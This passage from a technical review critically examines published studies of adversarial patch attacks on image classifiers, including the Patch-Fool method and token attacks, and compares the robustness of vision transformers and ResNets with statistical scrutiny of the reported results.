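| ResNet-50 over ViT-224 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Wide ResNet over distilled DeiT | 8.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-101 over distilled DeiT | 31.6 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| ResNet-101 over ResNet-50 | 29.6 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Distilled DeiT over DeiT | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

ResNet-50 and distilled DeiT differ by only six images, too few to distinguish them. ResNet-50's lead over ViT-224 only just passes the conventional significance threshold, and its z-score of 2.1 is weak evidence when there are nine pairs of a ResNet and a 224-pixel transformer to compare. ResNet-101 clearly differs from the transformers, but it differs almost as much from ResNet-50. The absence of attention can't explain such a large difference between the two ResNets, since neither has attention.

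These standard errors treat the two models' results as independent, although every model faced the same images. When two models tend to fail on the same images, the true standard error of the difference is smaller, and Miller gives the correction:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the models' per-image results. The paper does not report r, but it would have to be about 0.9 for the six-image difference between ResNet-50 and distilled DeiT to reach the conventional threshold. A correlation that high seems unlikely for two such different models.

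The last row of the table concerns Joshi and colleagues' conclusion that distillation improves robustness to one-token attacks. They based this on DeiT doing better than ViT-224, but DeiT did just as well without distillation, to within two images.

The evidence that transformers are less robust than ResNets is stronger at two patches. ResNet-50 still classifies 14 of the 301 images correctly, Wide ResNet gets 30 right, and ResNet-101 gets 97, while no transformer gets more than 3. ResNet-50's lead is small, though, since it misclassifies about 95% of the images, compared with about 99% for the transformers.

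The 256 scattered pixels do more damage than one patch to every 224-pixel model in the table. ResNet-101 has the highest score, but ResNet-50 ties with distilled DeiT, and Wide ResNet does worse than all four transformers. Wide ResNet still classifies 4 images correctly, against 18 for ViT-224. But Joshi and colleagues read these results, too, as showing that transformers are less robust than ResNets. Later sparse attacks on other models also gave a different ranking from theirs.

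### Blocks smaller than a token

The researchers next kept the number of blocks at five (15 for ViT-384) and varied their size. A block of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pixels fits inside one image patch, so the attacker controls only part of that patch's token.

| Model | 1 × 1 (5 pixels) | 4 × 4 (80 pixels) | 8 × 8 (320 pixels) | 16 × 16 (1,280 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 71.1 | 55.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
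| DeiT | 78.4 | 68.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Distilled DeiT | 83.7 | 68.1 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 76.4 | 54.5 | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.1 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 44.9 | 28.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.1 | 64.8 | 38.9 | 8.6 |

(MLP-Mixer's 5.3% in the last column conflicts with the 0.0% that the paper gives elsewhere for the same attack. ViT-384 fell from 68.8% to 31.9% and then to practically zero.)

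At the two smallest block sizes, the transformers match ResNet-101 or come close, and they clearly beat the other two ResNets. Attacking five single pixels lowers Wide ResNet's accuracy by 42 points and distilled DeiT's by only 4. Joshi and colleagues concluded that transformers can compensate for changes within a token, and that ResNets become more robust than transformers as the block approaches the size of a token.

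The first half of this may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because smaller blocks also contain fewer pixels. Comparing attacks with similar numbers of pixels is more informative. ViT-224 scores 9.3% against 320 pixels in five partial blocks, 13.6% against 256 pixels in one whole patch, and 6.0% against 256 scattered pixels. Filling one token exactly gives the attacker no special advantage here, and if anything, spreading the pixels over several tokens lowers the ViT's score more.

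The second half again depends on ResNet-101. When the attacked patch is 8 × 8 pixels, a quarter of a token's area, ResNet-101 already leads every transformer by more than 26 points, while ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet are about level with them. At full token size, ResNet-50 still classifies one image correctly and Wide ResNet two.

### Faint changes to whole patches

In the mixed-norm attack, the attacker still chooses K patches but can change each pixel value only slightly. The results table and the appendix give the limit as one grey level, but the set-up description gives it as eight, which would make the attack much stronger.

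| Model | 1 patch | 2 patches | 5 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| ViT-384 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 5.0 |
| DeiT | 72.4 | 46.8 | 6.3 |
| Distilled DeiT | 68.8 | 54.2 | 16.6 |
| MLP-Mixer | 63.8 | 37.9 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.4 | 55.8 | 31.2 |
| Wide ResNet | 54.8 | 32.9 | 11.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.1 | 55.1 | 32.9 |

The 224-pixel ViTs and the two ordinary ResNets are about equally robust when one or two patches are attacked, but both ResNets are much more robust at five. ResNet-50 leads distilled DeiT by 14.6 points there, with a z-score of 4.3, so this gap is the paper's best evidence that does not depend on ResNet-101. Under the dense attack of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, which had the same limit of one grey level, the ViTs were the more robust among models trained only on standard ImageNet.

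Wide ResNet is again the exception. It is clearly less robust than ViT-224 at one and two patches, and no more robust at five. MLP-Mixer, which has tokens but no attention, loses as much accuracy as DeiT.

### The larger test of 2023

Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, applied the same algorithm to 10,000 ImageNet images and a longer list of models. The large sample reduces the standard error to half a percentage point or less. The added models included ConvNeXtv2, a recent CNN, and BEiT, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches.

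| Model | No attack | 256 scattered pixels | 1 patch | 1 patch in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 85.1 | 48.7 | 73.1 | – |
| ConvNeXtv2-Base | 86.7 | 44.8 | 64.5 | – |
| ViT-224 | 85.0 | 25.4 | 59.5 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.1 | 33.8 | 54.5 | 49.5 |
| BEiT-Base | 84.7 | 29.3 | 54.5 | – |
| DeiT3-Base | 83.6 | 12.5 | 44.9 | – |
| Distilled DeiT | 83.2 | 24.1 | 44.0 | 17.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 9.0 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
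| Wide ResNet | 78.3 | 4.8 | 34.6 | 26.6 |
| ConvViT-Tiny | 73.5 | 18.4 | 4.0 | – |

ViT-224 now beats ResNet-101 by 4.9 points (z = 7), and distilled DeiT beats ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless describe vision transformers as less robust than ResNet-101 in this test, which is true of DeiT but not of ViT-224. They report that the CNNs are generally more robust at larger token budgets.

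Chance can't explain ViT-224's rise from 13.6% to 59.5%, and the 2023 paper doesn't discuss it. The group may have used different weights, since the accuracies without an attack also changed, by almost nine points for Wide ResNet. The attack may also have been weaker for some models. If the ViT weights were the same, the lower 2021 score is the better guide to that model, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

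The sparse version of the attack can fall well short of the best possible sparse attack. ConvViT-Tiny, a small transformer, keeps 18.4% accuracy against 256 scattered pixels but only 4.0% against one patch. A sparse attacker could pick exactly the pixels in that patch, so the best sparse attack would leave the model with 4.0% or less. Selecting pixels by their gradients on the clean image evidently missed a much better choice. The attack may also fall short on other models, by amounts nobody has measured, so small differences in the sparse column are hard to trust even with a large sample.

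### Differences between the tested models

Neither paper matched the training of the models it compared. The researchers wanted the best available version of each architecture. timm's *Model card for resnet50d.a1_in1k* lists ResNet-50 weights trained only on standard ImageNet, with accuracy on clean 224-pixel images ranging from 76.1% to 80.9% depending on the training recipe. Some ViTs were trained on far more data. The one in timm's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_224.augreg2_in21k_ft_in1k* was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on standard ImageNet. Neither paper identifies the ViT weights it used.

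The model labelled ResNet-101 was also a variant, ResNet-101-D, according to an appendix table in 2021 and the results in 2023. This variant replaces the opening 7 × 7 filter with three 3 × 3 filters and adds average pooling to some of the shortcut connections. Its input may also have been larger than 224 pixels. In 2023 it classified 82.1% of clean images correctly, which is closest to the 82.3% that timm lists for one set of weights at 256 pixels. The same weights reach 83.0% at 320 pixels, and another set reaches 80.4% at 224. A 16 × 16 patch covers 0.39% of a 256-pixel image, compared with 0.51% of a 224-pixel image, so the most robust ResNet may have faced a relatively smaller attack. Joshi and colleagues did scale budgets to the input size in 2021, but they mention extra patches only for ViT-384.

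In the 2023 paper, Joshi and colleagues trained Swin transformers that differed only in how far they shifted their local attention windows in alternate layers, which lets information cross the old window boundaries. With shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 3, robust accuracy against 16 × 16 blocks was 33.5%, 36.2%, 42.5% and 38.1%, while clean accuracy stayed between 81.0% and 82.1%. Every shifted model was more robust than the unshifted one at every block size tested, and a shift of 2 helped most.

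Swin's shift changes which tokens can attend to one another, but the tokens themselves do not overlap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the pattern of attention affects robustness to patches than that overlapping tokens protect a model, as they conclude. Swin also starts from squares of 4 × 4 pixels, so a 16 × 16 block covers sixteen of its tokens, and its high scores in the one-patch test do not measure robustness to a one-token attack.

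## How Patch-Fool uses attention to choose and optimise a patch

Patch-Fool (Fu et al., ICLR 2022) uses a ViT's attention weights to choose which image patch to attack. It selects the patch that the other tokens attend to most, then alters it to cause a wrong label and to make the model attend to it even more. Joshi and colleagues instead chose blocks by their gradients, a rule that works on any neural network.

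Patch-Fool grew out of the observation that ordinary PGD hardly changes the attention maps of DeiT-S. Fu and colleagues suspected that attention resists faint changes spread over the whole image, but not a large change to one of the patches it compares. They had a precedent in attacks on language models, which replace a word with a synonym.

### The objective

An image can be written as a matrix X with one row for each of its n image patches and one column for each of the d numbers in a patch. For a 224-pixel image, n = 196 and d = 768. The attacker's problem is to

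maximise J(X + 1ₚ ⊙ E, y) over p and E

where J is the loss, y is the true label and E is a matrix of changes the same size as X. The vector 1ₚ has a 1 in position p and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each row of E by the matching entry of that vector, so only row p of the image changes. The attacker therefore needs a position p and 768 numbers to add there. Patch-Fool fixes p first, using the clean image, and then optimises E.

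The basic attack sets no limit on how much a pixel's value can change, so it produces a visible square of noise. Two variants, Sparse and Mild Patch-Fool, restrict the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes. Fu and colleagues compare the noise's appearance to damage from a faulty sensor or lens, but ordinary image corruption had little effect on DeiT-small's predictions. When Gu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to 32 random patches per image, the model misclassified only 1.8% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

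### Choosing the patch

Patch-Fool gives every token j a score for the attention it receives in one layer:

sⱼ = Σₕ Σᵢ aⱼ⁽ʰ'ⁱ⁾

Here aⱼ⁽ʰ'ⁱ⁾ is the weight that token i gives to token j in head h. The attacker picks the image patch with the highest score, or the top few to attack several patches. DeiT-B has 12 heads per layer and 197 tokens, and each token's attention weights sum to 1 in each head. The scores in one layer therefore sum to 12 × 197 = 2,364, an average of 12 per token. The score counts attention from all tokens equally, even though the model computes the label from the class token alone.

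Fu and colleagues use the attention scores from layer 5. They reason that each token in an early layer still mainly represents its own image patch, while tokens in later layers have mixed in information from other patches. A high score in a late layer may therefore not identify an important part of the input.

It makes little difference which early layer is used to choose the patch. In one-patch attacks on DeiT-B, robust accuracy ranged from 21.0% to 24.0% across layers 1 to 6. Layers 1, 5 and 6 gave results within 0.7 percentage points of one another, less than the sampling error. Layer 5 gave 21.0% in this test but 22.1% in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

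ResNets have no attention weights to add up, so the attacker chooses patches by saliency, which is the average absolute value of the loss gradient over a patch's pixels. Joshi and colleagues' block score is nearly the same but uses squared gradients.

### Raising two losses at once

With the patch fixed, the attacker could simply raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label. Patch-Fool adds a second loss for each layer l, equal to the attention that the chosen patch p receives there:

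J_attn⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₕ Σᵢ aₚ⁽ˡ'ʰ'ⁱ⁾

The attacker maximises J_CE + α Σₗ J_attn⁽ˡ⁾, with α = 0.002. The attention loss J_attn⁽ˡ⁾ has the same form as the selection score, but the attacker computes it on the altered image and in every layer.

*STRAP-ViT* (2026), a later paper that proposes a defence, describes a patch attack on ViTs in similar terms. The attack increases the values in the attention matrix column for the adversarial patch's token, and so steers the class token. Patch-Fool's attention loss sums that column over all heads.

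The gradients of the two losses with respect to the pixels can point in different directions. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, studied the same problem in networks that learn several tasks at once. They define two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the component that points against the other.

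For example, suppose a patch has only two pixel values, the cross-entropy gradient is g = (2, 0), the attention gradient is a = (−4, 4), and α is 1. Cross-entropy rises fastest when the first pixel gets brighter, but the attention loss rises when that pixel gets darker. The dot product is −8, so the gradients conflict. A step along their plain sum, (−2, 4), darkens the first pixel and lowers the cross-entropy.

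PCGrad's formula for correcting the attention gradient is

a − (a·g / ‖g‖²) g = (−4, 4) − (−8/4)(2, 0) = (0, 4)

Adding the corrected gradient to g gives (2, 4). For a very small step, each loss changes in proportion to the dot product of the update and that loss's gradient, so one can compare the possible updates using these dot products.

| Update | Direction | Effect on cross-entropy | Effect on attention loss |
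|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | (2, 0) | +4 | −8 |
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | −4 | +24 |
| PCGrad, correcting both gradients | (1, 5) | +2 | +16 |
| Patch-Fool, correcting only the attention gradient | (2, 4) | +4 | +8 |

Patch-Fool's one-sided correction suits an attacker. In multi-task learning both tasks matter, so Yu and colleagues make each gradient give way to the other. An attacker wants a wrong label, and attention is only a means to it. In symbols, with aₗ for the attention gradient of layer l, Patch-Fool's update is

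δ = g + α Σₗ (aₗ − βₗ g), where βₗ = min(0, aₗ·g) / ‖g‖²

If a layer's attention gradient agrees with g, βₗ is zero and the attention gradient is unchanged. If they conflict, the formula removes the component that opposes g. The dot product of δ and g is therefore never less than ‖g‖², the rate at which cross-entropy would rise without the attention loss. If an attention gradient points exactly opposite to g, the formula removes it entirely and leaves g, whereas correcting both gradients would leave no update.

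This guarantee applies only to small steps in the direction δ. Patch-Fool passes δ to Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and rescales each pixel's step according to how large its gradients have been, so the steps don't follow δ exactly. The step size starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 5% every 10 iterations, to about 0.06 after 250 iterations.

### Results for DeiT and ResNet

Fu and colleagues tested three DeiTs, trained without distillation, and three ResNets on 2,500 random ImageNet validation images, using the official weights for every model. They compared DeiT-Ti with ResNet-18, DeiT-S with ResNet-50, and DeiT-B with ResNet-152. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are the most closely matched in computation, at 4.6 and 4.1 billion operations per image. DeiT-B needs about 50% more operations than ResNet-152.

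The main comparison uses the cross-entropy loss alone on every model, so attention affects only the choice of patch. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | No attack | 1 patch, random | 1 patch, saliency | 1 patch, attention | 2 patches, random | 2 patches, saliency | 2 patches, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.02 | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
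| ResNet-18 | 71.78 | 20.43 | 12.66 | – | 2.84 | 2.60 | – |
| DeiT-S | 79.53 | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15 | 31.57 | 24.00 | – | 9.66 | 6.65 | – |
| DeiT-B | 81.90 | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 | 2.22 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31 | 32.09 | 22.64 | – | 10.42 | 7.41 | – |

With one patch attacked, using the patch-selection rule most effective against each model, DeiT-S keeps 6.25% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 24.0%. That is about 156 correctly classified images against 600, a difference far larger than chance could explain. The paper's text gives the gap as 16.3 percentage points, but the table gives 17.75. DeiT-Ti also does much worse than ResNet-18, although their accuracy on clean images is almost equal.

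DeiT-B and ResNet-152, the largest pair, are about equally robust when the attacker changes one patch and uses cross-entropy alone. DeiT-B keeps 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-152 keeps 22.6%, a difference of 13 images (z = 0.4). DeiT-B's clean accuracy is 3.6 points higher, but the fooling rates, which adjust for this, are about 73% and 71%, still too close to distinguish. The paper's description of ViTs as consistently less robust than CNNs therefore doesn't hold for this pair in this setting.

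With two patches, the two models' accuracies clearly differ. DeiT-B falls to 1.3% and ResNet-152 to 7.4%, or about 33 correctly classified images against 185, though neither model is usable in practice at that accuracy. With four patches, which cover 2% of the image, no DeiT keeps more than 0.04% accuracy under any selection rule, and no ResNet keeps more than 1.3%.

### How much attention adds to the attack

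Choosing the patch by attention helps the attacker only slightly. When the attack changes one patch, this choice lowers robust accuracy by only 1.2 points more than a random choice does for DeiT-S, and by 2.6 points more for DeiT-B. Attacking a random patch already lowers DeiT-S's accuracy from 79.5% to 7.4%, which is 98% of the drop achieved with an attention-chosen patch. Changing almost any one patch is enough to fool this model on most images.

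Position matters more for ResNets. Choosing the patch by saliency instead of at random lowers accuracy by almost 8 more points on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and by 9.5 more on ResNet-152. A random patch still reduces ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 31.6%, so Fu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the attack is ineffective on ResNets without saliency guidance. The benefit of saliency disappears as the number of patches grows. With three patches, both selection methods leave ResNet-152 with 2.64% accuracy, and with four, random selection is slightly more damaging for all three ResNets.

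Gu and colleagues mapped the fooling rate at every patch position, which helps explain the contrast. Attacks on ResNet18 succeeded on about 20% of images when the adversarial patch was in a corner and on up to 60% when it was near the centre. On DeiT-tiny, the success rate was between 50% and 70% at most positions, and the corners were among the most effective. ImageNet photographs tend to have the main object in the middle, so the researchers repeated the ResNet test on images with the object in a corner. The centre was still the most vulnerable region, and they suggest this is because central pixels influence more of a ResNet's units.

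Saliency is a poor way to choose which patch to attack in the ViTs. Attacking the patch it selects leaves DeiT-S with 11.7% accuracy, 4.3 points more than attacking a random patch, and saliency also does worse than random selection on DeiT-Ti. Joshi and colleagues' block score has the same limitation, so their token attack may have made some ViTs look more robust than they were, while choosing good targets in the ResNets.

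Fu and colleagues tested the attention loss only on DeiT-B, choosing the patches by attention each time.

| Loss | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 22.12 | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Plain sum with the attention loss | 63.46 | 16.11 | 1.96 | 0.10 |
| Sum with conflicting parts removed | 18.95 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With the correction, the attention loss lowers robust accuracy against one patch from 22.1% to 18.95%. The z-score is 2.8, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small compared with the drop that cross-entropy causes alone. Lovisotto and colleagues later argued that this loss attacks attention weakly because it acts on the weights after softmax, where gradients are often tiny.

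Adding the losses without the correction greatly weakens the attack. DeiT-B then keeps 63.5% accuracy against one patch, nearly three times its accuracy when the attack uses no attention loss. Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker attack to poor convergence.

The scale of the attention loss may have contributed to the failed runs. By the published formula, an average patch in DeiT-B receives a total attention of 144 over 12 layers, which adds 0.29 to the objective after multiplication by α. A patch that captured all the attention in every layer would add 57. By comparison, cross-entropy is 6.9 for a model that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability. An optimiser could therefore raise the objective substantially by drawing attention to the patch, without changing the predicted label. It is uncertain whether this happened, because the paper doesn't report how much attention the patch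 received in the failed runs.

The evidence that Patch-Fool redirects attention is an example image, in which the attack visibly changed the attention maps that PGD had left almost intact. One image can't show how often this happens or whether the redirected attention caused the model's mistake.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation works elsewhere in the same image by optimising one for the central patch and copying it to every other position. Averaged over 128 images, it remained fairly effective on neighbouring patches but not on distant ones. So although DeiTs are weak at almost every position, the attacker has to optimise the pixels for the position being attacked.

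### Whether the comparison is fair

Patch-Fool was built to exploit ViTs, whereas the ResNets in the comparison were tested only with a general-purpose attack. A lower score for DeiT might therefore reflect the greater effort put into attacking it. With the full attention loss and one patch, DeiT-B scores 3.7 points below ResNet-152, a statistically clear difference (z = 3.2), but this loss has no counterpart for the ResNet. DeiT-B is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but the result doesn't show that ResNet-152 is stronger than DeiT-B, since an equally specialised attack might lower the ResNet's score too.

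The random-selection results answer much of this objection. With random selection, the attack uses neither attention weights nor saliency, and it applies the same cross-entropy loss to every model. All three DeiTs still do worse at one patch: DeiT-Ti trails ResNet-18 by 15.2 points, DeiT-S trails ResNet-50 by 24.2, and DeiT-B trails ResNet-152 by 7.3. The smallest of these gaps has a z-score of 5.8. The parts of Patch-Fool that use attention therefore did not cause the DeiTs' disadvantage.

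Choosing the patch position at random, however, makes the gap look wider, because a random position is almost as good as the best available rule for attacking a DeiT but clearly worse than saliency for attacking a ResNet. With saliency used on both designs, DeiT-S is 12.3 points behind ResNet-50, but DeiT-B is 2.0 points ahead of ResNet-152, with a z-score of 1.7. The two smaller DeiTs do worse than their ResNet counterparts under every rule that Fu and colleagues tried, while the result for the largest pair at one patch depends on the rule.

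A stricter test would try the attack at each of the 196 positions in an image and count the image as robust only if every attempt failed. This would remove any advantage from the choice of selection rule and would probably lower both designs' scores considerably. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report such a test.

Patch-Fool stops after 250 iterations on every model, which may also favour ResNets. In their successful attacks, Gu and colleagues needed an average of 294 steps to fool DeiT-small and 455 to fool ResNet50. They used a different optimiser with much smaller steps, so these counts don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a fixed limit could cut off more attacks on ResNets. Gu and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, and their DeiTs still did worse than their ResNets.

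The budget suits an attack on ViTs because the adversarial patch covers exactly one image patch. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of this alignment by placing a patch of the same size at a random location, where it could overlap several tokens. The fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, but DeiT-small remained more vulnerable than ResNet50, which the aligned patch fooled on only 30.6% of images.

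Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) released code with separate options for the patch selection rule and the loss, so users can run the attack on a DeiT with random patch positions and cross-entropy alone to see how much of a result depends on attention guidance.

### Official weights and matched training

Fu and colleagues left out the distilled DeiTs to make the comparison fairer, but the official weights still come from different training recipes. DeiT's heavier augmentation might help the DeiTs, since it made a ResNet-50 much more robust to the textured patches that Bai and colleagues tested. If augmentation also protects against Patch-Fool, equal training would widen the gap that Fu and colleagues found. But augmentation that helps against textured patches may not help against a single patch of freely chosen pixels.

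Gu and colleagues compare vision transformers and convolutional networks more directly. They matched the training and attacked both designs in the same way, which addresses the objections about unequal training and tailored attacks, although only for the two smaller model sizes. They set no limit on the pixel changes, used only the cross-entropy loss and averaged over 19,600 attacked images. One patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%, and a second patch raised these rates to 95.4% and 59.3%. One patch fooled DeiT-tiny on 63.3% of images and ResNet18 on 39.4%.

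The gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 is about the same in both studies. Fu and colleagues' random-selection scores convert to fooling rates of roughly 91% for DeiT-S and 59% for ResNet-50, a gap of 32 points, compared with 31 for Gu and colleagues. But Fu and colleagues' attack was much more successful against both designs. The two DeiT-S models had the same training recipe, so the difference of about 29 points between their fooling rates probably comes mostly from how each group optimised the pixels, and partly from which images they counted. This difference is many times larger than the gain from choosing the patch by attention.

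Lovisotto and colleagues also compared ResNet50 and DeiT-B using cross-entropy alone, running PGD for 250 steps on a patch fixed in the top left corner. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 55.1% for ResNet50 and from 82.0% to 36.0% for DeiT-B. This agrees with the other two studies, but the patch's position probably exaggerates the gap. Lovisotto and colleagues warn that a central patch could affect a CNN more. The position maps of Gu and colleagues support this, since the corners were the safest part of the image for ResNet18 and among the most vulnerable for DeiT-tiny.

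## How the density and strength of a perturbation change the ranking

DeiT-S outperforms ResNet-50 when an attacker changes every pixel faintly, but does worse when the attacker rewrites one image patch. Fu and colleagues built two variants of Patch-Fool to explore the range between these extremes, one varying perturbation density and the other perturbation strength. Density is the number of changed pixels within each attacked patch. Strength is how far each changed pixel, or the patch as a whole, may move from its original value. For example, turning ten of a patch's 256 pixels from black to white is a low-density, high-strength change, while shifting all 256 by one grey level is a high-density, low-strength change.

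Sparse Patch-Fool lowers the density and leaves the strength unlimited. Mild Patch-Fool limits the strength but may change every pixel in the patch. Fu and colleagues did not restrict both at once.

### Fewer pixels in each patch

Sparse Patch-Fool adds a mask M to the original objective:

maximise J(X + 1ₚ ⊙ (M ∘ E), y) over p, E and M, with ‖M‖₀ ≤ k

M is the same size as the matrix of changes E and contains only zeros and ones. The symbol ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, so a zero in the mask cancels the change at that place, and k sets how many changes survive. The attack learns the mask together with the changes:

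1. Give every entry of the mask a continuous score.
2. Set the k entries with the highest scores to 1 and the rest to 0, apply the masked change and compute the loss.
3. Compute gradients as if the cut-off in step 2 had passed the scores through unchanged. This trick is called straight-through estimation.
4. Update the scores and the pixel changes, and return to step 2.

Without step 3, the scores would never change, because a small change in a score usually leaves the top k unchanged, so its true gradient is zero. With step 3, the gradient for entry i is gᵢeᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel value and eᵢ is the proposed change. A switched-off pixel's score therefore rises if its proposed change would raise the loss, and the pixel can replace one that is switched on. However, eᵢ receives no gradient while the mask is zero, so the attack scores switched-off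 pixels using changes it has not yet optimised.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with DeiT-S first and ResNet-50 second. One whole image patch is 0.51% of the pixels.

| Share of pixels changed | Number of pixels | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches | Any of the 196 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 69.0 / 57.0 | 67.2 / 51.8 | 66.0 / 48.0 | 68.4 / 49.2 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 59.7 / 49.0 | 56.5 / 40.5 | 52.2 / 34.1 | 51.4 / 24.2 |
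| 0.3% | 151 | 26.8 / 30.7 | 21.5 / 21.0 | 15.6 / 12.6 | 14.0 / 0.8 |
| 0.4% | 201 | 16.6 / 26.5 | 11.7 / 16.5 | 7.6 / 9.5 | 6.8 / 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 251 | 7.9 / 24.0 | 6.3 / 13.7 | 3.6 / 6.9 | 3.6 / 0.2 |
| 0.6% | 301 | – | 3.2 / 11.2 | 1.7 / 5.6 | 1.9 / 0.1 |
| 0.8% | 401 | – | 0.9 / 8.6 | 0.3 / 3.7 | 0.4 / 0.0 |

When the attacker is limited to one patch, DeiT-S is 10.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 with 0.1% of pixels changed, but 3.9 points less accurate with 0.3% changed. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance on 2,500 images. Linear interpolation puts the crossover at about 0.25%, or 124 pixels, roughly half of the patch. When the attacker may use any patch, DeiT-S stays ahead at every budget, but its lead means little at the larger ones. At 0.5%, it classifies about 89 of the 2,500 images correctly, compared with 4 for ResNet-50.

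Fu and colleagues conclude that high density makes ViTs less robust than CNNs. The same interpolation for the other columns shows that the ranking changes at different densities.

| Attacked patches | Total pixels at the crossover | Average pixels per patch | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 124 | 48% |
| 2 | 155 | 78 | 30% |
| 4 | 181 | 45 | 18% |

With the total fixed at 251 changed pixels, the ranking changes between 8 patches (an average of 31 changed pixels per patch) and 16 patches (an average of 16). DeiT-S falls behind at a lower density when the attacker can reach more patches. Joshi and colleagues provide an independent check, since their attack changed five square blocks and also left the rest of each image patch unchanged. Their undistilled 224-pixel ViTs were ahead of ResNet-50 when the blocks filled 6% of a patch and slightly behind at 25%, which is consistent with a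 crossover near 18%.

The ranking of the larger models reverses at a higher density. When the attacker changes 201 of the 256 pixels in one patch, DeiT-B still leads ResNet-152 by 32.1% to 25.1%. The two were level when the attacker changed the whole patch using cross-entropy loss alone. With two patches, DeiT-B falls behind at a density of about 56%.

Extra patches only add to the attacker's options, so the lowest possible score cannot rise as patches are added. Some of the scores do rise, which means the attack did not find the lowest possible ones. ResNet-50's score at 0.05% rises from 38.5% with 32 patches to 49.2% with all of them, and DeiT-S's score at 0.5% rises from 1.4% with 16 patches to 3.6% with all. Fu and colleagues describe the ViT's decline as saturating, but an optimiser that misses effective pixels would produce the same pattern. Replacing each score with the lowest one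 from any smaller set of patches still leaves DeiT-S ahead when all patches are allowed, by 65.1% to 38.5% at 0.05% and by 1.4% to 0.1% at 0.5%.

### Smaller changes to whole patches

Mild Patch-Fool runs the ordinary attack but brings the perturbation back within a set limit after each update. For an L-infinity limit, it clips every value to within ε of the original. For an L2 limit, it scales down the perturbation so that its total length across all attacked patches is at most ε. The L-infinity results for DeiT-S and ResNet-50, again as robust accuracy, are as follows.

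| Limit in grey levels (ε × 255) | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.8 / 51.2 | 54.7 / 36.7 | 40.3 / 23.0 | 28.3 / 15.0 |
| 16 | 60.6 / 43.7 | 34.6 / 23.2 | 17.4 / 12.2 | 7.3 / 5.9 |
| 32 | 45.8 / 35.2 | 15.1 / 14.9 | 3.5 / 5.8 | 0.6 / 2.4 |
| 64 | 30.8 / 29.2 | 5.1 / 10.4 | 0.5 / 4.3 | 0.0 / 1.1 |
| 128 | 14.5 / 24.6 | 1.2 / 7.7 | 0.0 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
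| No limit | 6.3 / 24.0 | 0.2 / 6.7 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

With one patch, DeiT-S is clearly ahead at 32/255, level within the sampling error at 64/255 and ten points behind at 128/255. Interpolation puts the crossover at about 73/255. It moves down to about 33/255 with two patches, 27/255 with three and 23/255 with four. For DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 with one patch it comes later, at about 112/255. (The two-patch row for DeiT-Ti repeats two of DeiT-S's scores to the second decimal, probably through a copying error, so it is not a sound basis for a crossover.)

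Under an L2 limit on one patch, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 score about the same at ε = 4 (22.8% and 24.2%), but at ε = 6 DeiT-S drops to 9.7% while ResNet-50 scores 24.1%. An L2 budget of 4 spread evenly over the 768 values in a patch changes each value by 37 grey levels, half the strength at the L-infinity crossover. An L2 attacker can concentrate the change where it does the most damage, which may be why a smaller total is enough.

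In both experiments, the order changes mostly because ResNet-50's score levels off. Removing the 64/255 limit on the perturbation in one patch lowers ResNet-50's score by only 5 points, but DeiT-S's by 24.5. Increasing the number of changed pixels in one patch from 151 to 251 lowers their scores by 7 and 19 points, respectively. ResNet-50 still classifies about a quarter of the images correctly whatever this attack does to the chosen patch, while DeiT-S has no comparable minimum score.

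### Two opposite results for scattered pixels

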